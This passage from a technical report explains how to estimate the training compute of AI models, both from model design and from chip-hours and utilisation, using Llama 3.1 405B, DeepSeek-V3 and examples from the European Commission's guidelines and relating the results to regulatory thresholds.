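Erben and colleagues also give a fuller count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ operations, 6 or 7% above the simple formula, and conclude that 6ND is good enough in most cases. It clearly is for Llama, but about 5% of the training text accounts for nearly half of the attention operations. A developer who trained mainly on long documents would get a very different result.

The fuller count also depends on how attention is counted. Some researchers include all pairs of tokens, including the pairs the model never uses, which link a token to later text. This doubles the attention term and would put Llama at 4.3 × 10²⁵. Porian and colleagues noticed that Hoffmann and colleagues and a scaling study by the Chinese company DeepSeek had used the doubled figure, and suspected that both had overlooked the need to halve it. The higher figure is defensible if the software computes the unused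 pairs and discards them. A figure below 4.06 × 10²⁵ is also defensible, because Meta blocked attention between unrelated documents in the same sequence.

### When attention is small enough to ignore

Kaplan and colleagues left attention out of their training totals and stated when this is safe. In a standard Transformer each layer has about 12d² parameters, so N is about 12Ld². Dividing the attention term by this gives

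Lnd ÷ 12Ld² = n ÷ 12d

Their condition requires the width to be larger than the text length divided by 12. If the two are equal, attention takes as much arithmetic as all the parameters do, and the simple formula gives half the true total. Attention becomes negligible only when the width is much larger, as it was in most of their experiments. They used texts of 1,024 tokens, so the threshold was a width of only about 85.

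The Commission's guidelines state a different condition. They offer 6ND for some "dense large" language models, and footnote 13 defines a model as large when its parameter count is significantly greater than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. Kaplan and colleagues also use a twelfth of the context length, but they compare it with the model's width, which is far smaller than its parameter count.

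Suppose a developer trained a model with Llama's design on sequences of 1,048,576 tokens, about a million. A twelfth of that is 87,381.

| Condition for ignoring attention | Number to compare with 87,381 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues: width | 16,384 | fails |
| Commission's footnote: parameters | 405,000,000,000 | passes, by a factor of 4.6 million |

The attention term would be about 2.2 trillion, more than five times the parameter count, and 6ND would give less than a sixth of the real total. Yet the model easily meets the footnote's condition, as would practically any other model. One with a billion parameters meets it by a factor of a hundred even with a context of 120 million tokens. According to the footnote, the condition is meant to ensure that attention's contribution is negligible. Of the two conditions, only the one on width would do this, so most likely someone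 wrote "parameters" where the original had the width.

The slip may never matter in practice, because the guidelines separately call for an estimate accurate to within 30%, whatever the method. A developer who relied on the footnote for the million-token run would miss that margin by a long way. But the footnote is falsely reassuring, and small models are affected first because they can be narrow enough for attention to matter at quite ordinary text lengths. One model in Hoffmann and colleagues' study had 1.6 billion parameters, 28 layers and a width of 2,048. Training that design on sequences of 8,192 tokens would add 29% to the simple formula's total because of attention. A run estimated with 6ND at 0.9 × 10²³ FLOP would then take about 1.16 × 10²³, which is above the level at which the Commission treats a model as general-purpose. With sequences of 32,768 tokens, attention would more than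 double the total.

The simple formula can be even less accurate for very small models. *Don't be lazy* (2025), a study of how to train deep Transformers efficiently, includes a model with 63 layers and a width of only 256. The model has 49.8 million parameters outside its embeddings and was trained on 1.5 billion tokens, so the simple formula gives 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The study's detailed count is 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly three times as much. Attention and the embeddings account for most of the difference.

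Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula if training moves mainly to sequences of more than 100,000 tokens. That threshold is reasonable for a model as wide as Llama but far too high for one with a width of 2,048. A rule based on n ÷ 12d, where n is the sequence length and d is the model's width, would work for both.

### Counting only the active parameters

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model from late 2024, is an exception to the assumption that every parameter is used on every token. Most of its layers replace the single feed-forward block of a dense model with many smaller blocks, called experts. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists 257 experts in each of these layers, with about 44 million parameters each, or 11.3 billion in total. One expert processes every token. A small extra matrix scores the other 256 for each token,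 and only the eight with the highest scores process it. Each token therefore uses about 0.4 billion of the 11.3 billion parameters.

Across the whole model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters are active for each token. The model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters instead would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high. DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but the wrong figure would put it at six times that threshold and well above Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters, but only for dense models, so a reader who misses the word "dense" could easily make this error.

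Erben and colleagues apply the same principle to models in which many individual parameters are zero. Some Nvidia chips can skip the zeros if there are two in every group of four parameters. In that case only the non-zero half should count.

The figure of 37 billion leaves out a module that DeepSeek used only during training, to predict one token further ahead. The published parameter counts describe the model as people use it, without this module. The module amounts to roughly one more layer on top of 61, and probably adds a few per cent to the total.

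DeepSeek also lengthened the context after the main run, in two phases of 1,000 steps each. The batch sizes imply about 63 billion tokens per phase. In the second phase, the sequences were 131,072 tokens long. A twelfth of that is 10,923, which is more than the model's width of 7,168, so Kaplan and colleagues' condition fails. The attention term, calculated from the width, is about 57 billion, compared with 37 billion active parameters. Using fewer experts per token reduces computation in the feed-forward part but not in attention, so attention takes a larger share of the total in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one of the same width and depth. For DeepSeek-V3, the effect on the total was still tiny because the long sequences made up less than 1% of the training text.

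DeepSeek and Meta also published details of the chips they used, which allow a separate check on both totals.

### Frozen parameters, shared weights and repeated data

Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, leaving its parameters unchanged while they train the rest. When Meta taught Llama 3 to understand speech, it froze the language model and trained only an encoder and an adapter, which turn sound into input for the language model. A frozen parameter needs no gradient of its own, which saves 2 of the 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The other 4 remain because the error signal still has to travel back through the language model to reach the parts being trained. Erben and colleagues give 4 FLOP for frozen parameters in general. Each token would take 280 billion FLOP in a frozen model of 70 billion parameters, instead of 420 billion.

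The figure should be lower still when the frozen part comes first. If a developer freezes an image encoder and trains only the language model that receives its output, no error signal has to go back through the encoder, so each encoder parameter takes only the 2 FLOP of the forward pass. The same count applies to a frozen copy of a model that developers run only for comparison, as in some kinds of post-training. For one such stage of Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama, Erben and colleagues count 6 FLOP per parameter for the model in training and 2 for the frozen copy. With 150 million tokens, the stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is negligible compared with Llama's pre-training.

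Many image models break the link between parameters and operations in the other direction, because they use each parameter many times. A convolutional network slides a small grid of parameters, called a filter, across the image and repeats the same multiplications at every position. Epoch AI's guide has an example with images of 400 by 400 points and five values at each point. The layer has 16 filters of 5 × 5 × 5 parameters, 2,000 in all, and moves them two points at a time, so each filter stops at 200 × 200 positions. The forward pass takes

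2 × 2,000 × 40,000 = 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP

Counting 2 FLOP per parameter would give only 4,000 FLOP. Epoch AI suggests counting connections instead. A parameter that the model uses at 40,000 positions counts as 40,000 connections, and each connection takes 2 FLOP.

The guide gets this example wrong. It puts the layer at about 10¹² FLOP because it uses the image's height and width where its own formula has the filter's. The result is 6,400 times too high, and it makes the image layer seem to account for nearly all of the model's compute, when a later layer takes about eight times as much. Hand counts are simple, but a single wrong term can easily go unnoticed without a rough estimate to check the answer against.

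Finally, D has to be the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats, which can be much larger than the dataset. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a language model with 2.6 billion parameters that trained on a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times. That makes about 10 trillion tokens and roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the Commission's level for general-purpose models. Using 61 billion for D would give less than 10²¹ FLOP.

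Kaplan and colleagues avoided this error by writing their formula as 6NBS, where B is the number of tokens in a batch and S is the number of steps. They used D for the size of the dataset. Their standard run had 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens, or 131 billion tokens in total, from a dataset of about 22 billion. Using their D in 6ND would therefore understate the compute of a full run about sixfold. Most projects also repeat some sources more than others. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their main model on 3.4 passes through its Wikipedia text but on only about an eighth of its computer code.

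### How a counting rule changed a scientific result

Choices like these helped to produce one of the best-known disagreements in AI research. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute. A bigger model learns more from each token, but it also uses more FLOP per token, so the budget covers less text. Somewhere in between is the model size that gives the lowest loss. Researchers describe how this best size grows with the budget as a power law:

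N ∝ Cᵃ

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power of about 0.73. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.50. For a hundred times more compute, the first result implies a model 29 times larger trained on 3.5 times more text, while the second implies a tenfold increase in both.

According to Porian and colleagues, the 2020 result influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model of about 70 billion parameters, which outperformed larger models trained with a similar amount of compute. They also compared the two rules directly at 10²¹ FLOP. The optimal size was 4.7 billion parameters under the older rule and 2.9 billion under theirs. They trained a model of roughly each size, and the smaller one did better.

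*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes much of the gap between the two studies' results to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embeddings because this gave them cleaner curves. Their models used the same table for the input embedding and the output layer, and they left out the operations of both, even though the output layer performs matrix multiplication. That multiplication is a negligible share of the arithmetic in a large model but can be most of it in a small one, and their study used models from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion.

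Porian and colleagues' models show how this distorts the exponent. The smallest has 5.2 million parameters with the output layer and 0.33 million without it. The largest has 902 million with it and 826 million without. The largest is therefore 174 times the size of the smallest if the output layer is counted, and about 2,500 times if it isn't. If text should grow in proportion to model size, the true value of a is 0.50. Leaving out the output layer changes both the model sizes and the compute totals, so a line drawn between these two models would have a slope of about 0.60.

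Pearce and Song tested the idea in two ways. First they used the loss formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues to simulate models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range. When they left out the embeddings, the exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78. Then they trained five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. From the same training runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

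Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs and two datasets. Their starting exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' published figure includes a later adjustment for batch size. Without that adjustment, the 2020 exponent was 0.88.

| Corrections so far | Exponent, OpenWebText2 data | Exponent, RefinedWeb data |
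|---|---|---|
| None (2020 method) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the output layer's operations | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up, when training takes smaller steps | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the later slowdown in step size to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Counting the output layer is the largest single correction, accounting for between two fifths and a half of the total change. This is a smaller share than Pearce and Song's simulation suggests. Porian and colleagues' estimate is probably more reliable, because they trained models of up to 900 million parameters and changed the training settings as well as the count. Pearce and Song's runs were tiny, and they accept that other differences between the two studies played some part. Neither paper supports Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation that the discrepancy came from how the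 2020 study reduced its step size over a run. Correcting this moved the exponent by only about 0.03.

Adding the attention term hardly changed Porian and colleagues' exponents, because attention added between 10 and 21% at every model size. An error that is a similar percentage for all models shifts the fitted line up or down without changing its slope. Leaving out the output layer did change the slope, because that layer's share of the count fell from 94% in the smallest model to 8% in the largest.

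Researchers still use both conventions. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) follows Kaplan and colleagues in using 6ND without embeddings, even though it is about how performance depends on context length. Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters, partly because embeddings hold some of what a model has learned. Counting all of them may be right for predicting loss, but Porian and colleagues' definition is more accurate for counting operations because it includes the output layer, which involves multiplication, and leaves out the input table, which doesn't.

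## Estimating operations from chips, hours and utilisation

Many developers publish neither the number of parameters nor the amount of training text, so outsiders can't use 6ND. They can still estimate training compute from the machines that did the work. The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

This estimate of training compute is the product of four numbers: the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation. The first three give the operations the chips would have performed at full speed, and utilisation is the fraction that training used. If a developer adds chips partway through a run, the European Commission suggests calculating each period separately and adding the results. For a cluster with several kinds of chip, it recommends using their average peak speed, weighted by the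 number of each kind.

Sources often combine the number of chips and the hours they ran into a single figure, in chip-hours. Ten chips running for five hours use 50 chip-hours. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), so many sources write GPU-hours instead.

### Chips and hours

Developers who publish chip-hours usually put them in a technical report or a model card, a short document that accompanies a model's release. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists 1.46 million H100-hours for the smallest of its three models, 7.0 million for the middle one and 30.84 million for the 405B model, a total of 39.3 million. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported the total as the figure for the 405B model alone, overstating that model's chip-hours by 27%.

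Multiplying the size of a cluster by the length of a run is riskier than using published chip-hours. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's cluster had about 24,000 H100s, but pre-training used at most 16,384 of them, and only 8,192 at one stage. The paper also gives statistics on breakdowns over a 54-day period, which is easy to mistake for the length of the whole run. Running 16,384 chips for 54 days comes to 21.2 million chip-hours, less than 70% of the total on the model card.

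DeepSeek's figures are easier to check against each other. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* reports that pre-training took 180,000 H800 chip-hours per trillion tokens. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on the company's 2,048 chips. Lengthening the context took another 119,000 chip-hours and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. This total covers the official training run but excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and its experiments with designs and data.

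### Reading a datasheet

The chip's datasheet lists its peak speed, usually as several figures. Nvidia's product page for the H100 gives these figures for the SXM version, which goes into large servers.

| Number format | Printed figure (teraFLOP/s) | Figure for ordinary training (teraFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format) | 989 | 494.5 |
| BF16 (16-bit) | 1,979 | 989.5 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 3,958 | 1,979 |

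The printed figures are twice as high because they assume sparsity, the regular pattern of zeros that some Nvidia chips can skip. On the product page only an asterisk marks this. An early H100 datasheet from Nvidia (2024) explains in a footnote that the speeds are half as high without sparsity. Ordinary training doesn't use this pattern, so the right number for a 16-bit run is about 989, which the page doesn't print in the 16-bit row at all. (It does appear one row up, where it means something else.)

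The figure of 1,979 is especially easy to misuse because it is both the 16-bit speed with sparsity and the 8-bit speed without it. Using it for a 16-bit run doubles the estimate, and using 3,958, the 8-bit speed with sparsity, quadruples it.

Errors with 32-bit numbers can be larger still. The H100 page lists 67 teraFLOP/s for plain 32-bit arithmetic and 494.5 without sparsity for the shortened TF32 format, more than seven times as much. Software can switch to TF32 when a programmer asks for 32-bit multiplication, so a paper that mentions only "32-bit training" doesn't show which peak to use. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), a study of power use in training, lists a peak of 156 teraFLOP/s for "FP32" on an A100, the chip before the H100, and explains that this is the TF32 speed.

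The version of the chip matters less. The H100 NVL, which Nvidia sells for other kinds of server, is about 16% slower at 16-bit arithmetic than the SXM version.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) clearly states the peak it uses for a newer chip, the Nvidia B300 Max-Q. It gives 2,250 teraFLOP/s as the dense (without sparsity) 16-bit speed of a single chip. This speed is about 2.3 times that of an H100. If Nvidia's usual ratio holds, the speed with sparsity would be 4,500 teraFLOP/s, and a reader who saw only that figure could easily double the estimate.

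Developers don't always report the number format used in training. Epoch AI suggests assuming 32-bit numbers for most work before 2019 and the fastest 16-bit format for large models from companies. That advice is now incomplete, because a large model might also have been trained with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek-V3 was.

Some engineers calculate utilisation against a lower peak that real programs can reach, rather than the datasheet's peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that trained language models on filtered data, measured an average of 558 teraFLOP/s per H100. That is 56% of Nvidia's peak of 989, but 70% of 794.5, an estimate of the fastest matrix multiplication the chip can achieve in practice. Multiplying the 70% by Nvidia's peak would overstate the compute by about a quarter.

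### Model FLOP utilisation

Chips fall short of their peak because they often wait for data from memory or from other chips. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, measure the shortfall with model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which they take from Chowdhery and colleagues' paper on Google's PaLM language model:

MFU = operations the model needs per second ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s)

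The developer calculates the numerator of the utilisation ratio, in operations per second, from the cluster's logs. These record how many tokens the cluster processes per second, and the developer multiplies this by the number of operations each token needs.

In benchmarking instructions from Nvidia, a cluster training Llama 3.1 405B takes 12.8 seconds for a batch of 252 sequences of 8,192 tokens. Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per sequence, so the model needs

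252 × 2.17 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 12.8 ≈ 4.27 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

If the cluster had 1,000 H100s, each would contribute 427 teraFLOP/s. The MFU would be 43% measured against the 16-bit peak, or 22% against the 8-bit peak.

The count per sequence is calculated from the model's design, so MFU depends on what that count includes. Nvidia's figure is 9% higher than 6 FLOP per parameter per token would give, mostly because it counts the unused pairs of tokens in attention. The MFU formula in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), which follows the PaLM paper, also includes these pairs. For Llama 405B, leaving them out would lower the MFU by only about 4% with sequences of 8,192 tokens, but with sequences of 131,072 tokens it would lower a reported MFU of 38% to 27%.

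An estimate based on the developer's own MFU is therefore not an independent check on a design-based count. Substituting the definition into the hardware formula gives

chips × seconds × peak × (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (chips × peak) = tokens × FLOP per token

The number of chips and their peak speed cancel out when the hardware-based total is calculated from model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), because MFU is the operations per second estimated from the model's design divided by the chips' combined peak speed. If the developer wrongly counted each multiply-add as one operation, the MFU and the hardware-based total would both be half their correct values, and the total would match the equally wrong design-based total.

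Very large errors can still show up, because utilisation can't exceed 100%. For example, counting all of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones would give an MFU of around 600%, measured against the 16-bit peak. Catching smaller errors requires a utilisation figure from another source, such as similar training runs. That figure is independent of the operation count calculated from the model's design, but much less precise.

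### Recomputation and hardware FLOP utilisation

Chips sometimes perform operations that training doesn't strictly need. The backward pass uses numbers from the forward pass, called activations. In the toy layer, the chip multiplies error signals by the inputs 2, 1 and 3 to work out how each parameter should change, so it must still have those inputs. Activations take up a lot of memory in a large model. Korthikanti and colleagues found that ordinary training of four models with between 22 billion and a trillion parameters would have needed more than the 80 gigabytes available on each A100.

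One solution, called recomputation, is to keep only the activations at the boundaries between layers and repeat the forward pass through each layer when the backward pass reaches it. If the chip repeats everything, the second forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6. The toy layer's 36 FLOP would become 48, an increase of a third. In a test on one layer of the 22-billion-parameter model, recomputation increased the time for a forward and backward pass by 39%, from 19.6 to 27.2 milliseconds.

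Korthikanti and colleagues reduced this overhead by recomputing only the parts of attention that use a lot of memory but little arithmetic. For a model of GPT-3's size, this cut activation memory by 70% and added 2.7% to the operations. Splitting some of the remaining activations across chips saved more memory without adding arithmetic.

Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) includes the repeated operations, while MFU leaves them out. The gap depends on how much the developer recomputes:

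| Training of a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s | MFU | HFU |
|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation | 42.1% | about 56% |
| Selective recomputation | 54.2% | about 55% |

The MFU figures come from Korthikanti and colleagues. The HFU figures are calculated from them by counting a third more operations for full recomputation and about 2% more for selective recomputation. The chips worked at nearly the same speed in both cases, but with full recomputation a quarter of their operations were repeats. Selective recomputation trained the model 29% faster.

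The hardware formula gives the operations the model needed if MFU is used, and the operations the chips performed if HFU is used. The Commission says developers don't have to count recomputation towards the total. It doesn't explain why, but repeating a calculation produces the same numbers, so the model learns nothing extra from it. Counting the repeats would also make the total depend on how much memory the chips had. Two developers could train identical models on identical data, and one would report 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP while the other, with less memory, would report 1.07 × 10²⁵ and cross the EU's threshold.

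### A busy chip is not a fully used one

Monitoring software usually shows "GPU utilisation", the share of time during which the chip was running any program. This is different from both MFU and HFU. A chip that spends most of a calculation waiting for data from memory can show 100%, although its arithmetic circuits are mostly idle. The 2026 study of power use recorded GPU utilisation and MFU separately. Erben and colleagues point out that GPU utilisation also can't be used to distinguish 16-bit training from 8-bit inference on the same chip.

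The Commission's guidelines define the last input of the hardware formula as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", without specifying which kind of utilisation. Their worked examples use 50%, which makes sense as an MFU but would be low for the monitoring figure during a large training run. Erben and colleagues define the input more clearly, as the achieved speed as a percentage of the theoretical peak. A developer who used a monitoring figure of 95% when the MFU was 40% would report about 2.4 times the real total.

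### Choosing a utilisation figure

If a developer doesn't publish its utilisation, an outsider has to guess it. Epoch AI recommends 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. It considers utilisation above 75% very unlikely, even on a single chip. Actual values vary a lot. The models in *Deep Ignorance* trained at 56%, and Llama 3.1 405B at 38 to 43%. Beam's pre-training reached only 21% in 2026, on much newer chips, so better hardware doesn't guarantee higher utilisation.

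Even for one model, measured utilisation depends on when the developer measures it. Beam's was 21% during steady running, but 18% when averaged over all the training steps, including the slow ones after each restart. In a later stage with sequences of about 32,000 tokens, the median was 13.7%. Applying Epoch AI's default of 30% to Beam's pre-training would overstate the compute by two thirds relative to the 18% average, and applying the 21% figure to the later stage would overstate that stage's compute by about half. When a developer publishes chip-hours for each stage, it is better to use a separate utilisation figure for each.

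### Two image models and a suspicious language model

Image GPT, an OpenAI model that generates images one point at a time, is a simple case. OpenAI reported that its large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an older Nvidia chip with a 16-bit peak of 125 teraFLOP/s. Epoch AI's estimate is

2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI hadn't stated the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16 bits because the model was large and came from a company. It normally assumed a utilisation of 30 to 40%, but chose 30% here because the V100 reaches its 16-bit peak only with certain model designs. At 40%, the estimate would have been 1.08 × 10²² FLOP.

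The Commission's guidelines include an unnamed image model with a billion parameters, whose model card gives 200,000 A100-hours. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 teraFLOP/s, slightly below Nvidia's 312, and a utilisation of 50%:

200,000 × 3,600 × 300 × 10¹² × 0.50 = 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP

The Commission rounds this figure to 10²³, which is also its threshold for general-purpose models. The model exceeds that threshold only if utilisation was above about 46%. Epoch AI's default utilisation of 40% for networks other than language models would give 0.86 × 10²³. The chip-hours alone are therefore not enough to determine whether the model exceeds the threshold.

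One of the Commission's language models raises a more serious doubt. Model H has a billion parameters, and its model card gives 370,000 H100-hours. With a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%, the Commission arrives at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. But a model of that size needs only about 6 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, so it would have had to process

6.5 × 10²³ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 108 trillion tokens

No other model on the list trained on more than 36 trillion tokens of text. If Model H had trained on that much, its total would have been about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP and the chips would have run at roughly 16% of their peak. With less than about 17 trillion tokens, the total would have been below 10²³ FLOP. Perhaps the chips ran inefficiently, or the hours include other work, such as running a larger teacher model for distillation. Either way, the assumed 50% utilisation probably overstates the compute that went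 into the model itself. We would miss this problem if we used the hardware formula without a rough count based on the model's design.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published both the chip-hours and the MFU for Llama 3.1 405B. The 30.84 million H100-hours come to 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. At the full 16-bit peak, the chips would have performed

1.11 × 10¹¹ × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Meta reports an MFU of 43% with 8,192 chips, 41% with 16,384, and 38% for the longest sequences. The total is therefore between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The design-based count was 3.8 × 10²⁵ with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ with attention included. The count with attention implies an average MFU of 37% over all the hours on the model card, slightly less than the lowest figure Meta reports.

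Downtime is the most likely reason for much of the gap. The MFU figures describe training while it was running, but during the 54 days for which Meta published statistics, 466 interruptions stopped the job, more than eight a day. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. The model card describes its hours as the total GPU time required for training, which could well include the stops. With a utilisation of 41% for 90% of the time, the total would be

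1.10 × 10²⁶ × 0.41 × 0.90 ≈ 4.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is almost exactly the fuller design-based count. The close match is partly luck, since 90% is only a lower limit. Erben and colleagues also cite an estimate that chip failures during the run reduced utilisation by just 1%, though Meta's figure for useful time covers maintenance and software faults as well.

Two smaller causes may have contributed. The hours may include post-training, which the design-based count leaves out. Meta may also have counted unused pairs of tokens in attention, which would raise the MFU slightly at the usual sequence length and considerably at the longest.

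Recomputation doesn't explain the gap. MFU excludes it by definition, and Meta saved enough memory in other ways to train on sequences of 8,192 tokens without it.

These uncertainties are small compared with the effect of a wrong input. Each row below changes one number in the same calculation, using an MFU of 41%:

| Input for Llama 3.1 405B | Estimated total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Correct chip-hours and 16-bit peak | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
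| 54 days on 16,384 chips | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours for all three Llama models | 5.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 16-bit peak with sparsity | 9.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit peak with sparsity | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Utilisation of 100%, from a monitoring tool | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

The last two mistakes would put the model above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, although its real total was less than half that.

### DeepSeek-V3

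For DeepSeek-V3 it makes more sense to run the calculation backwards, because the design-based total of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is well established and the open question is utilisation. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. If their arithmetic was as fast as the H100's, the 2.788 million chip-hours imply the following:

| Peak speed used | Total at full speed (FLOP) | Implied utilisation |
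|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 989 teraFLOP/s | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| 8-bit, 1,979 teraFLOP/s | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 17% |

The pre-training hours match the 14.8 trillion tokens more closely, and counting only those hours raises the first figure to 35% and leaves the second at about 17%. DeepSeek used a mixture of 8-bit and more precise arithmetic, so neither peak applies to the whole run. Its real utilisation, measured against the right peak for each operation, was between these two figures.

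Both rows describe the same training run and the same number of operations, since an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. The chips did the same work in the same time, even though 33% utilisation looks ordinary and 17% looks poor. Keeping a chip close to its peak is harder when the peak is twice as high, because memory and network connections don't get faster along with the arithmetic.

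This can mislead an outsider who chooses the right peak but pairs it with a default utilisation. Suppose someone knew only the chip-hours and used Epoch AI's default of 30%. With the 16-bit peak, the estimate would be 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 10% of the design-based count. With the 8-bit peak, which is closer to how the chips really worked, it would be 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the design-based count. The default comes from experience with older models and formats, so it doesn't carry over to 8-bit training. Using the 8-bit peak with sparsity would give 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put DeepSeek-V3 above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

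## How accurate the estimates are

For Llama 3.1 405B, the design-based and hardware-based totals were within about 25% of each other. Meta had published all the inputs for both methods, including the utilisation. Few developers of leading models publish that much, so the accuracy of a typical estimate depends on how well an outsider can guess the missing inputs.

### Models that allow both calculations

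In 2022, Epoch AI calculated training compute from both model design and hardware use for a few models whose developers had published enough information. The two results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Epoch AI considers the design-based count more exact, because hardware utilisation is hard to estimate, and suggests using the hardware-based method as a check.

Erben and colleagues made a larger comparison in 2025, with 23 pairs of estimates for models in Epoch AI's database. On average, the two estimates in a pair differed by a factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. If the factor is always the larger estimate divided by the smaller, and so never below 1, these figures imply that at least one pair differed by a factor of about 2.5 or more. Probably most pairs agreed closely and a few were far apart.

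The study also gives an R² of 0.897. R² measures how closely the points on a chart follow a line, and 1 is a perfect fit. A high value is easy to get when the models vary enormously in size. If the two estimates for every model differed by a factor of two, half of them in each direction, and the models were spread evenly over six powers of ten, R² on a logarithmic chart would still be about 0.97. The average difference, a factor of 1.4, is more useful for judging whether a particular model is above a threshold. With a difference of that size, one method could give 0.85 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the other 1.19 × 10²⁵, which are on opposite sides of a 10²⁵ threshold.

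Neither comparison provides much evidence about models from secretive developers, because a model can be in the sample only if its developer published the design, the amount of training data, the chips and the training time. Even a single estimate is often impossible. Of the 70 notable models that Epoch AI counted for 2023, only 44 had a compute figure of any kind. Developers who publish all the inputs may also train in more conventional ways than those who publish none.

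Agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both totals can leave out the same stage of training, and a hardware-based total that uses the developer's own MFU partly repeats the design-based count. Erben and colleagues stress that both methods give only approximations. Drivers, compilers and the chip's instruction set all affect which operations the hardware performs.

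Disagreement between a developer's two totals can be more informative than agreement. Chip-hours normally cover everything the chips did, while a design-based count covers only the stages someone remembered to include. Erben and colleagues suggest that a large gap, like the one for the Commission's Model H, could be a sign of undercounting and a reason to investigate.

### Counting operations as the program runs

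Profilers count operations as a program runs, but when Epoch AI wrote its 2022 guide, it found none that did so reliably for training. It tested Nvidia's Nsight and tools from PyTorch, a widely used software library for building and training models. Several other profilers worked well for the forward pass alone, but most profilers gave wrong counts for the backward pass. Many of these tools were made for people who wanted to run finished models more cheaply, which takes only forward passes. Epoch AI cites an estimate that running finished models accounts for 70 to 90% of all computation.

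If a profiling tool leaves out the backward pass, the user can simply multiply the forward-pass count by three, but only if they know about the omission. For a training run that took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the uncorrected count would be 0.8 × 10²⁵, and the model would appear to be below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

PyTorch includes a tool called FlopCounterMode that counts the FLOP in both the forward and backward passes. It intercepts each low-level operation, reads the sizes of the matrices involved and counts two FLOP for each multiply-add. The backward pass consists largely of the same kind of multiplication, so the tool can count it the same way. If several chips each hold a full copy of the model and process equal shares of the data, the developer can count the FLOP in one training step on one chip and multiply by the number of chips and steps.

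FlopCounterMode comes close to the built-in counter that *Please Report Your Compute* called for in 2023, but it still produces a design-based count. It calculates operations from the sizes of the matrices, regardless of what the chip does with them, and adds nothing for an operation it has no formula for. It also counts what the program runs, which may differ from what the model needs, so the total includes recomputation. A developer who wants to exclude recomputation, as the Commission allows, has to switch it off for the measurement or subtract it afterwards.

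### Estimating operations from electricity use

A profiler needs access to the training program, which a developer may not want to share. But arithmetic uses electricity, which an inspector can measure without seeing any code.

One researcher tested the idea in 2026 on a workstation with two V100 chips. The researcher trained small Transformers on random tokens with 91 combinations of settings, such as width, number of layers and text length, and kept the 88 that used the chips heavily. During each run, sensors recorded the chips' power draw, how busy their memory was, and how much data they sent each other. The researcher took FlopCounterMode's count as the true number of operations.

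With power alone, the calculation is roughly

operations = (energy used − energy for everything except arithmetic) ÷ energy per operation

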